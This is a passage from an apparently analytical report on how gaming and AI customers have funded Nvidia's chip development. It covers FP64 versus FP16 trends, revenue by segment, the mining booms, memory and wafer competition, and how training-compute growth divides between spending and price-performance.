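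Other estimates differ widely. "Huang's law", Nvidia's own measure, gives a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, or a doubling every 0.8 years. It compares the P100 running in FP16 with the B200 running in FP4 and skipping zeros. The lower precision and skipped zeros account for a factor of about ten. The research group Epoch AI found that FP16 speed grew by only 36% a year, against 62% in this study, but Epoch covered 170 devices of many kinds and treated Tensor Cores separately. The 62% figure is probably more relevant to AI buyers, who mostly use Nvidia's data-centre chips and their Tensor Cores.

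The figures for individual chips show a clear jump, while a smooth curve can't show when the change happened. The best available speed for 16-bit work rose 18-fold from the M40 in 2015 to the V100 in 2017, whereas doubling every 1.43 years would have given less than a threefold increase. The next 32-fold increase, from the V100 to Rubin, took nine years, or a doubling every 1.8 years. So the two years in which Nvidia added fast FP16 and Tensor Cores account for much of the rapid average growth.

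The gap between FP16 and FP64 suggests which customers mattered most to Nvidia, but the two doubling times for FP64 are easy to misread. The group with few FP64 cores includes many cards based on gaming or workstation designs, which had always offered little FP64 capability. It also includes the B300, so the trend for chips with many FP64 cores leaves out the sharpest cut in FP64.

Comparing FP16 and FP64 speeds on the same chip is more informative. An FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times as many one-bit products as an FP16 multiplier, so FP16 will be much faster even on a chip designed to favour neither format. That can explain why FP16 is 15 or 16 times as fast as FP64 on the V100, A100 and H100, but not why it is 61 times as fast on the B200 and 1,800 times as fast on the B300. By then Nvidia was filling space that could have held FP64 circuits with circuits for AI arithmetic, because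 far more of its customers wanted them.

### What happened to the scientists

Scientists now have to adapt their programs to chips designed for somebody else, as neural-network researchers did in 2004. Nvidia makes up for the shortage of FP64 (64-bit floating-point) hardware by emulating it on Tensor Cores. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*, the software splits each 64-bit number into several small whole numbers, multiplies the pieces on the Tensor Cores and reassembles the result. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, this raises FP64 matrix multiplication from 33 trillion operations per second to about 200 trillion. Rubin also has a new 12-bit whole-number format that suits the method.

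AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, objects that emulation works well only for large, dense matrix multiplications. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26, touts native double-precision* (2026), AMD says these make up less than 10% of scientific workloads and that emulation can need up to three times as much memory. AMD has an interest in making this case, because it sells the MI430X, a scientific accelerator with a native FP64 speed of 288 trillion operations per second. But the limitation is real, and Nvidia's figure of 200 trillion doesn't apply to simulations that mainly use other kinds of calculation.

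AMD's range shows how hard it has become to serve both science and AI with one chip. The MI430X does 9.2 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, while the MI455X, AMD's chip for AI, does 40.3 quadrillion. Nvidia is also developing a separate chip for science. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that the chip will have more than 50,000 ordinary cores and arrive in 2028, though Nvidia has not disclosed its FP64 speed.

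Governments still have some influence. Darío Gil, the US under secretary of energy for science, says the heads of AMD and Nvidia assured him that they would keep supporting FP64, according to ServerNews' *Американская «Миссия Генезис» будет во многом полагаться на «ненастоящие» FP64-вычисления*. He argues that AI needs it too, because laboratories use exact simulations to produce training data for faster neural networks. Nvidia (2026) now advertises Rubin's native FP64 to supercomputing centres, several of which have ordered the chip. But Rubin is no faster at FP64 than its predecessor from 2022, which suggests that scientists are not Nvidia's first priority.

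### Keeping gaming cards out of data centres

Nvidia's limit on FP64 in GeForce cards had steered scientists towards the more expensive Teslas, but it did not stop AI companies from filling servers with gaming cards, as bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* pointed out.

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that a computer needs to use the cards properly. A new clause banned "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. TechPowerUp (2017) reproduced a notice from Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, that dated the change to 30 November. Sakura stopped offering new servers of a type that used Titan X cards.

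The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, at $699, with the Tesla V100, at over $9,000. That version of the V100 does about 14 trillion FP32 operations per second and the 1080 Ti about 11 trillion, so the data-centre card cost roughly ten times as much for the same FP32 speed ($640 per trillion, against $62). Programs that could use the V100's Tensor Cores ran at up to about 112 trillion operations per second, or $80 per trillion. The clause therefore most affected users whose software could not yet use Tensor Cores and those who could not afford $9,000 for a single card.

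Nvidia justified the ban by saying that gaming cards were not designed to run day and night in hot, crowded racks. That is a fair point about cooling and warranties, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia needed to ban the practice even for customers who accepted the risk, or why it exempted cryptocurrency miners, who also run cards around the clock. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that many people saw the ban as a way to make customers buy Tesla cards. Nvidia said it did not intend to stop researchers from using gaming cards on a smaller scale, so a laboratory like the one in Toronto could keep using them. The restriction was still in Nvidia's driver licence in 2026.

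### Tensor Cores come to games

In 2018, a year after Volta, Nvidia put Tensor Cores into gaming cards with its Turing generation. GfxSpeak's *The tale of Turing* says that designs for graphics and for computing, which had diverged, converged again in these two generations. Gamers had not asked for fast matrix multiplication, and Nvidia had to find them a use for it.

Its main answer was DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling). The game draws each frame at a low resolution, and a neural network running on the Tensor Cores enlarges it and fills in the missing detail. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, but if the game draws at 1920 × 1080, the ordinary cores calculate only 2.1 million, a quarter of the total. Running the network also takes time, but usually much less than drawing the other three quarters.

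The first version of DLSS needed separate training for each game, worked in few games and often looked blurry. DLSS 2, released in 2020, used one network for all games and combined information from several successive frames. It became a major reason to buy an Nvidia card. Since 2025 DLSS has also been able to generate up to three extra frames for each one the game draws. If it also enlarges each drawn frame to four times as many pixels, conventional rendering may produce only one pixel in 16.

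As with CUDA, Nvidia sold gamers the hardware before there was much software for it. This time, however, it left Tensor Cores out of the cheaper Turing cards, the GTX 16 series of 2019, presumably because it doubted that buyers of $200 cards would pay for them.

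## When did AI money overtake games money, and who subsidises whom now?

Nvidia's data-centre sales first exceeded its games sales in the quarter from May to July 2020, and first did so over a full year in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023. By fiscal 2026, gamers supplied 7% of Nvidia's revenue. AI buyers now pay for most of Nvidia's research, but they also outbid gamers for memory. Phone buyers still pay much of the cost of the factories that make AI chips.

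### Eleven years of accounts

The table covers fiscal 2016 to 2026, in billions of dollars. Its figures come from Nvidia's annual and quarterly accounts, including *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* and *Revenue by Market Platform*. The totals also include workstations, cars and other products.

| Fiscal year | Games | Data centres | Total | Research | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
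| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 56.1% |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 58.8% |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 59.9% |
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 2.4 | 61.2% |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 62.0% |
| 2021 (data centres lead for one quarter) | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 62.3% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 64.9% |
| 2023 (data centres lead for the full year) | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 56.9% |
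| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 75.0% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | about 18.5 | 71.1% |

Data centres led games only narrowly in 2020, with revenue of $1.75 billion that quarter against $1.65 billion (GfxSpeak, 2021). Games would have stayed well ahead if Nvidia had not just bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that contributed $540 million, or about 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Games regained the lead the next quarter, when new GeForce cards came out, and kept it until early 2022.

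Fiscal 2023 is a firmer date, because data-centre revenue would have exceeded games revenue even if games revenue had not fallen by 27% that year. Most of the year came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so data centres took the lead before the chatbot boom, which then widened it. Data-centre revenue also includes scientific supercomputers and general networking, and Nvidia does not publish AI's share, so AI alone may have overtaken games somewhat later.

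### Who could have paid for the research?

A more direct test of who was subsidising whom than total sales is whether one group of customers could have paid for all of Nvidia's research without the others. In fiscal 2016, research spending equalled 47% of games revenue, so games could have covered it with a gross margin of 47%. Nvidia's average was 56%. Data centres could not have covered it at any margin, because research cost nearly four times what they brought in.

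In fiscal 2020, data centres would still have needed a margin of 95% to cover all of Nvidia's research spending on their own. A year later they needed 59%, slightly less than the company's average margin of 62%. Fiscal 2022 was the last year in which games could have covered the research at Nvidia's average margin, and since fiscal 2025 Nvidia has spent more on research than gamers have spent on its products. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it spent $13.4 billion on research (NVIDIA, 2026), almost exactly its revenue from everything outside data centres.

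The games subsidy therefore lasted longer than the history of chip design suggests, because gamers were still covering most of Nvidia's costs while it designed Volta, its first chip with circuits specifically for neural networks. Nvidia must have done much of that work in fiscal 2016 and 2017, when data centres supplied 7% and 12% of its revenue.

AI buyers now cover Nvidia's fixed costs many times over, and gamers get some benefit because GeForce cards share much of their basic design and software with data-centre GPUs. It is hard to say how much they gain, because a lot of the research goes into things they will never use, such as links between thousands of GPUs. A games company that took in $16.0 billion and spent 27% of it on research, as Nvidia did in fiscal 2016, would have a research budget of about $4.3 billion. So gamers come out ahead on design if more than about a quarter of Nvidia's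 $18.5 billion research budget is useful to them. That seems plausible, but Nvidia's accounts don't show whether it is true.

AI buyers also pay far more than their share of Nvidia's research costs. Nvidia's research spending fell from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2016 to 9% in fiscal 2026, while its gross margin rose from 56% to 71%. The fiscal 2026 margin would have been about 73% without a $4.5 billion charge linked to the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that US export rules stopped Nvidia from selling. Most of the extra money has become profit, and only a small part has gone into anything that could improve a gaming card.

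In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its overall gross margin was 74.8%, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects this to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter because it is absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already priced. Nvidia plans to raise prices in its next fiscal year.

### Games lose their own line

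Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how much of that $115.8 billion came from games, because in May 2026 the company merged games with workstations, robotics, cars and several other products in a category called Edge Computing (NVIDIA, 2026). Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* compared eight quarters reported both ways and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the four old categories outside data centres. The last full-year figure for games is therefore $16.0 billion, for fiscal 2026, which The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) puts 41% above the year before.

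Edge Computing, which includes games, brought in $8.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, so games were at most 7% of NVIDIA's revenue and probably between 3% and 5%. Games revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and fell by 14% in the next quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia results for fourth-quarter and Fiscal 2026*). That leaves about $3.7 billion, or 3% of the October 2026 total if games revenue hardly changed afterwards. If games instead kept their share of Edge Computing, they would have reached about $5.2 billion. The lower figure looks more likely, since Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) attributes the category's latest growth to workstations and to computing for robots and other physical AI.

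Nvidia also reports a Graphics segment, which had sales of $9.8 billion in the same quarter. The segment includes workstation graphics as well as games, though journalists sometimes treat its sales as a figure for games alone.

### Two mining booms

Gamers had already competed with richer buyers when cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards. In 2017 and early 2018, rising coin prices made it profitable to buy GeForce cards in bulk for mining, and many cards sold for at least 50% above list price. Nvidia's sales of products specifically for miners reached $289 million in the quarter to April 2018. Then coin prices fell and miners stopped buying. Nvidia's games revenue dropped to $954 million in the quarter to January 2019, 45% less than a year earlier. In a statement that TechPowerUp reproduced, Huang blamed "post-crypto excess channel inventory", meaning unsold cards at distributors and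 shops. Lower sales of console chips added to the decline.

Nvidia had counted most of the miners as gamers because they bought gaming cards through ordinary shops. In May 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that in two quarters of 2017 Nvidia had reported strong growth in games without disclosing that mining was a significant cause. Investors needed to know this because miners' demand depended on coin prices and could vanish quickly. Counting miners as gamers also means that the games column in the table overstates what gamers spent in fiscal 2018, and probably in fiscal 2021 and 2022.

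The second mining boom began in late 2020, when the pandemic had already increased demand for PCs and disrupted chip supply. The GeForce RTX 3080 had a list price of $699 but resold for around $2,000 at the peak in spring 2021. Nvidia halved the mining speed of some new gaming cards and launched separate cards for miners, which brought in $550 million in fiscal 2022. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings* notes that Nvidia still could not measure how much miners had added to its games sales. Ethereum's miners had no use for GPUs after September 2022. Nvidia's games revenue fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter ending in April 2022 to $1.57 billion in the quarter ending in October, though the end of lockdowns and a weaker economy also contributed.

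When the miners gave up, gamers could buy their used cards cheaply. Gamers can't expect the same from AI companies, because a data-centre GPU has no display outputs and doesn't fit in a home PC. AI companies also mostly compete with gamers for the parts that go into cards, especially memory, rather than for finished cards as the miners did.

### How AI buyers outbid gamers for memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI accelerators. They also make standard PC memory and the graphics memory on gaming cards, and all three are made on similar silicon wafers. Micron says a gigabyte of its recent HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory. An Nvidia B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, which therefore takes the wafer capacity of roughly 864 GB of standard memory, enough for 54 gaming cards with 16 GB each.

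Nvidia earns more from scarce memory when it puts that memory in AI chips rather than gaming cards. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a CNBC report, puts Nvidia's profit at 69% on AI chips and 40% on games, and the price of a Blackwell chip at around $40,000. The following table uses those figures and the list prices of two gaming cards. Its third column converts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into the amount of ordinary memory it displaces.

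| Product | Price | Ordinary memory displaced | Sales per GB | Profit per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (192 GB of HBM) | $40,000 | 576 GB | $69 | $48 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 32 GB | $62 | $25 |
| GeForce RTX 5060 Ti | $429 | 16 GB | $27 | $11 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the profit rates are averages for whole lines of business. Even so, memory used for a B200 brings Nvidia about twice as much profit as memory used for its most expensive gaming card, and more than four times as much as memory used for a mid-range one. Nvidia therefore gives up the least profit by losing gamers on a budget. Memory makers have a similar incentive. In December 2025, as AI data centres pushed up demand, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to free up supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

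Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. Their share rose partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers. The three HBM suppliers have practically sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Epoch calculates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

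By May 2026, the RTX 5090 was selling for more than $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. That is twice its list price at launch in January 2025. But people also buy this card for its 32 GB of memory, to run AI models on their own computers, so it isn't a typical gaming card. The Jerusalem Post relayed a forecast that prices for whole PCs would rise by a more modest 17% in 2026.

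Gamers also had less to buy. The same article says 2026 could be the first year in three decades without a new GeForce generation. Nvidia's published highlights for the first half of fiscal 2027 include new versions of DLSS and a chip for Windows PCs, but no new GeForce card.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said consumer demand had declined modestly because of higher memory and system prices (MarketBeat, 2026). Many gamers think Nvidia has chosen to abandon them. Both accounts can be true, because when a company gives scarce memory to its best-paying customers, the others face higher prices and some stop buying. But AMD's gaming business suffers from the same shortages, so Nvidia's priorities can't be the whole explanation.

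Some of the anger is about AI's effect on the games themselves rather than hardware supply. The Jerusalem Post describes fears that DLSS 5, which uses AI to alter a game's graphics more heavily than earlier versions, will override artists' work and make games look alike. In the feature that NYU Tandon summarises, Julian Togelius, a professor there, calls gamers' relationship with AI "an ongoing culture war". Some gamers don't want better DLSS, which was supposed to be one of the benefits they got from AI research.

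Nvidia's games revenue reached a record in fiscal 2026, so the claim that the company has abandoned gamers needs qualifying. The squeeze is recent, and even in the weak quarter to January 2026 games revenue was 13% higher than a year earlier.

### Would gaming cards be expensive anyway?

Gaming cards were getting more expensive before AI companies had much influence on the market, so the AI boom can't have caused that early increase. The GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 in 2017, or about $850 in 2022 dollars. The RTX 4080, one step below the top of its range, cost $1,199 when it came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

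Manufacturing costs explain part of the price increase. By published estimates, a 300 mm silicon wafer cost about $4,000 on the process used for the 1080 Ti and about $17,000 on the one used for the 4080. A wafer holds roughly 120 of the older chips or 150 of the newer, smaller ones. If every chip worked, the cost per chip would rise from about $33 to $113. If Nvidia keeps a gross margin of 60%, the extra $80 adds $200 to the price, a little over half of the real increase. Weak competition and the high prices gamers had paid during the mining boom probably account for much of the rest.

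This explanation fits 2026 prices poorly. The RTX 5080 launched in January 2025 at $999, less than its predecessor, the 4080, even though the AI boom was under way. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and cost over $4,000 in May 2026, but it was still the same card, made on the same process. The cost of making its processor could hardly have risen enough to double the price.

Gamers are also keeping their cards for longer. The GTX 1060, from 2016, was the most common card in the monthly survey by Steam, the largest PC games store, until late 2022. Fewer sales mean each card has to cover more of the fixed costs. Longer use also makes a high price easier to accept, since $1,000 for six years costs the same per year as $500 for three. But high prices are also a reason to keep an old card, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Slower upgrades reduce demand, so they can't explain a sudden shortage.

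Rising costs and slower upgrades therefore help explain the high list prices of 2022, but competition for memory explains the 2026 jump much better.

### Who pays for the factories?

Gamers and AI companies both depend on factories that neither could have paid for alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. An AI accelerator needs three main inputs: logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating; high-bandwidth memory (HBM); and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS.

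Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the dies from the most advanced production lines at TSMC and its competitors. It worked out how many chips they had made, mainly from their revenue, and multiplied by the silicon, packaging and memory in each chip. It then compared the totals with world supply, allowing for the months between making a die and shipping a finished chip. A later Epoch estimate, published in May 2026, puts their share of the dies at about 11%, and their share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025.

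AI buyers thus pay for nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so AI's own spending now supports both technologies. But AI used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, or about 400,000 of 3.3 million. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, of which 13–14%, or some $7 billion, went on logic dies. If other customers paid a similar price per wafer, they spent about $50 billion. These customers, who made chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment, contributed far more than AI did to the cost of developing the processes and building the factories.

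The split understates AI's contribution, however. Epoch counts only accelerators, but AI data centres also contain many networking chips and ordinary processors. AI's share is higher in TSMC's own figures, which include packaging and more chip designers. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators had supplied a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, compared with 29% from smartphones.

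Phone makers have also paid for new manufacturing processes when they were most expensive. A new process produces many defective chips at first, and large AI chips are more likely to contain a defect than small phone chips. If defects are scattered at random with a density D per square centimetre, the share of good chips of area A is roughly e^(−DA). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82% of 1 cm² phone chips would work, but only 20% of 8 cm² AI chips. Apple sold phones with 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so phone buyers had paid for the early years of that process by the time Nvidia's Blackwell used a refined version of it in 2024. Nvidia's Rubin moved to 3 nanometres in 2026, three years after the iPhone did.

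That head start is shrinking. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, and AMD has already used the process for the main computing dies in its MI455X accelerator. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025, largely because of demand for AI. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI's share grows, and notes that AI chip designers can get more of it by outbidding other customers. Phone makers would then face competition like that which gamers already face for memory.

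## Has compute for AI grown faster since AI began to pay for it?

When a laboratory triples its spending on chips and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed as a year earlier, its compute grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold. In general:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Each term is a yearly growth factor, and price-performance means calculations per second per dollar of hardware. AI companies and their investors decide how much to spend. Price-performance depends on chip makers and whoever pays for their research. If AI money has improved chips faster than games money did, price-performance should have started to grow faster.

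Epoch AI found in 2022 that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. According to its data for 2006 to 2021, the price-performance of the GPUs that researchers trained them on doubled roughly every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Spending must therefore have grown by a factor of 4/1.4, or about 2.9, a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounted for ln 1.4/ln 4, or about 24%, of the growth in compute, and spending for the other 76%.

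A training run uses chips for only part of their working life, which adds a step. Suppose a laboratory runs N chips for a time t. Each chip has a price p, a peak speed v and a working life L, and on average does useful work at a fraction u of its peak. The run costs N·p·t/L and performs N·v·u·t operations. Dividing operations by cost gives:

operations per dollar = (v/p) × u × L

An Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and has an FP16 peak of 990 trillion operations per second. Running at 40% of that peak for four years, it performs about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1.7 × 10^18 per dollar. A run of 10^25 operations therefore uses up about $6 million worth of chips, not counting servers, networks and electricity. Laboratories can also get more compute per dollar without better hardware by running their chips at a higher share of their peak.

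### Training compute took off around 2010

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the best-known early series, *AI and Compute*, in 2018. They estimated the operations used to train well-known models from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. They counted the operations in the network where they could, and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by the training time and an assumed rate of use. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, gives the trend's doubling time as 3.43 months, or 11-fold growth a year. With GPUs improving by about a third a year, spending per model would have had to grow more than eightfold a year.

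The choice of models explains much of that speed. Amodei and Hernandez picked results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and AlphaGo Zero used far more than almost anything else in 2017. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used a broader sample of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months in the deep-learning era that followed. They also identified a group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. Compute within that group doubled only about every ten months.

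When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with many more models, it recommended a single growth rate of four- to fivefold a year for both notable and frontier models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. That rate is quite uncertain, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. AI companies often keep their training compute secret, so many recent data points are estimates.

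The next table applies the identity to three periods.

| Period | Training compute per year | Price-performance per year | Implied spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 1.5× | 1.35–1.54× (mostly CPUs) | 1.0–1.1× |
| 2010–2022 | 4× | 1.33–1.40× (GPUs, 2006–2021) | 2.9–3.0× |
| Since 2020 | 5× | 1.49× (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 3.4× |

Before 2010, researchers spent barely more on each model from year to year, and relied on computers getting cheaper to increase training compute. Around 2010, training compute began to grow much faster, almost entirely because spending did. Since then, its growth rate has risen from fourfold a year to fivefold at most, and may not have risen at all, since the estimated range for the latest period includes fourfold. Growth did not jump in a comparable way when Nvidia began designing chips for AI in 2017, or when its data-centre revenue passed its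 games revenue a few years later.

Direct estimates of training costs roughly agree with the last row. Epoch AI now estimates that these costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave an earlier estimate of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. It multiplied the chip-hours of the final training run by the depreciated price of the hardware, added 23% for networking, and then added the cost of energy. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, operations per dollar must have grown 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in chip price-performance shown in the table. Many laboratories switched from FP32 to 16-bit numbers on Tensor Cores in those years, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

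The extra spending went on more chips and longer training. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, reports Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew 1.7-fold, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold, which together increased compute about 3.6-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer for long. A 100-day run that gets 1.5 times longer every year would take 506 days after four years, and by then a laboratory would do better to start later on newer chips.

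### Chips sold and chips in use

Training runs use only part of the world's AI chips, so chip sales provide a second test. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many AI chips the largest designers sell each quarter. It converts these to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations with an H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

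Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. Its data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

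Epoch AI has also published quarterly spending and performance per dollar for 24 AI chips, in constant 2025 dollars, which makes it possible to split the growth. Speed here means operations per second times the number of bits per operation, so that a chip gets no extra credit just for using shorter numbers. (The first two rows overlap by one quarter.)

| Quarters compared | Spending | Price-performance | Compute sold |
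|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

The surge of 2023 came almost entirely from higher spending. After ChatGPT, companies bought as many H100s as they could get, and each dollar bought hardly more speed than the year before. By 2025 hardware progress was contributing more than spending, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips had replaced the H100. Yearly figures depend heavily on when a new generation arrives. The fitted trend in price-performance over all 12 quarters is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but the rise was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance nearly doubled each year.

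The installed stock has grown at a similar pace. It exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Around the same time, Epoch AI estimated that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It had earlier estimated growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019 for Nvidia chips alone. The difference suggests that growth sped up after AI became the main customer, although the two estimates cover different sets of chips and overlapping years.

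Peak speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs AI agents. An agent may work with hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text) at once, so memory matters as much as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measures how many agent requests the world's chips could serve at the same time. This capacity grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Li's standard request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate. By that measure, one Nvidia GB300 can serve as many requests as eight H200s, which succeeded the H100 and have more memory.

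The 4.6 figure is a calculated potential that does not account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The pace is also likely to slow, because the step from the GB300 to Rubin is a factor of about 2.2 per GPU, compared with eight for the previous step.

Training compute has grown about twice as fast each year as the compute of newly sold chips. This is possible because even the largest runs use a small part of total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Fifteen million H100s have a combined 8-bit peak of 3 × 10^22 operations per second, and at a third of that speed they would finish the run in about 14 hours.

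Companies have also concentrated more chips in one place. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year (Epoch AI). But leading laboratories cannot increase their share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so large a share that their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips.

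### Did price-performance improve faster under AI?

The broadest data for the gaming era come from Epoch AI's set of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. It grew 26% a year for the cards with the best price-performance at any given time. However, the set runs five years past 2016 and includes workstation and data-centre products.

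Individual gaming cards show the change over the decade before 2016 more clearly. The GeForce 8800 GTX, released in November 2006, cost $599 and could perform up to 0.35 trillion FP32 operations per second. The GTX 1080, released in May 2016, also had a list price of $599 but could perform up to 8.9 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, speed per dollar rose about 31-fold in nine and a half years.

Epoch AI compares two AI accelerators, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025, which is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own CPU. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much. It does roughly 200 times as much computation, which Epoch measures as operations times bits, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. The table compares this result with other ways of counting, using the B300's published speeds and the same price ratio.

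| Chips compared | How speed is counted | Gain per dollar | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX (2006) to GTX 1080 (2016) | FP32 | 31× | 43% |
| P100 (2016) to B300 (2025) | FP32, ordinary cores | 1.3× | 3% |
| P100 (2016) to B300 (2025) | FP16, fastest circuits | 19× | 39% |
| P100 (2016) to B300 (2025) | Operations × bits | 37× | 49% |
| P100 (2016) to B300 (2025) | FP16 on the P100, FP4 on the B300 | 120× | 70% |

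Depending on the row, price-performance has nearly stopped growing since 2016 or has grown much faster than it ever did when games paid for the chips. The 3% figure understates the gains from AI chips, because hardly anyone buys a B300 to do FP32 arithmetic on its ordinary cores. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts FP32 speed, so it misses most of what AI buyers have gained from shorter formats. The 70% figure overstates the gains, because an operation on 4-bit numbers does less than one on 16-bit numbers, and laboratories still use longer formats for part of their work.

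FP16 is the fairest single format to compare, because AlexNet's generation used FP32 for the job that FP16 and bfloat16 did later. The 39% a year from these two chips is close to the gaming cards' 43% and to the 41% that *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found across a wider range of products. A large part of the 39% came from the V100's Tensor Cores. FP16 speed per dollar grew roughly sixfold after inflation, or 25% a year, from the V100 (a little over $9,000 in 2018) to the B300 (about $40,000). So progress in a fixed format was slower once AI had dedicated circuits than it had been for gamers.

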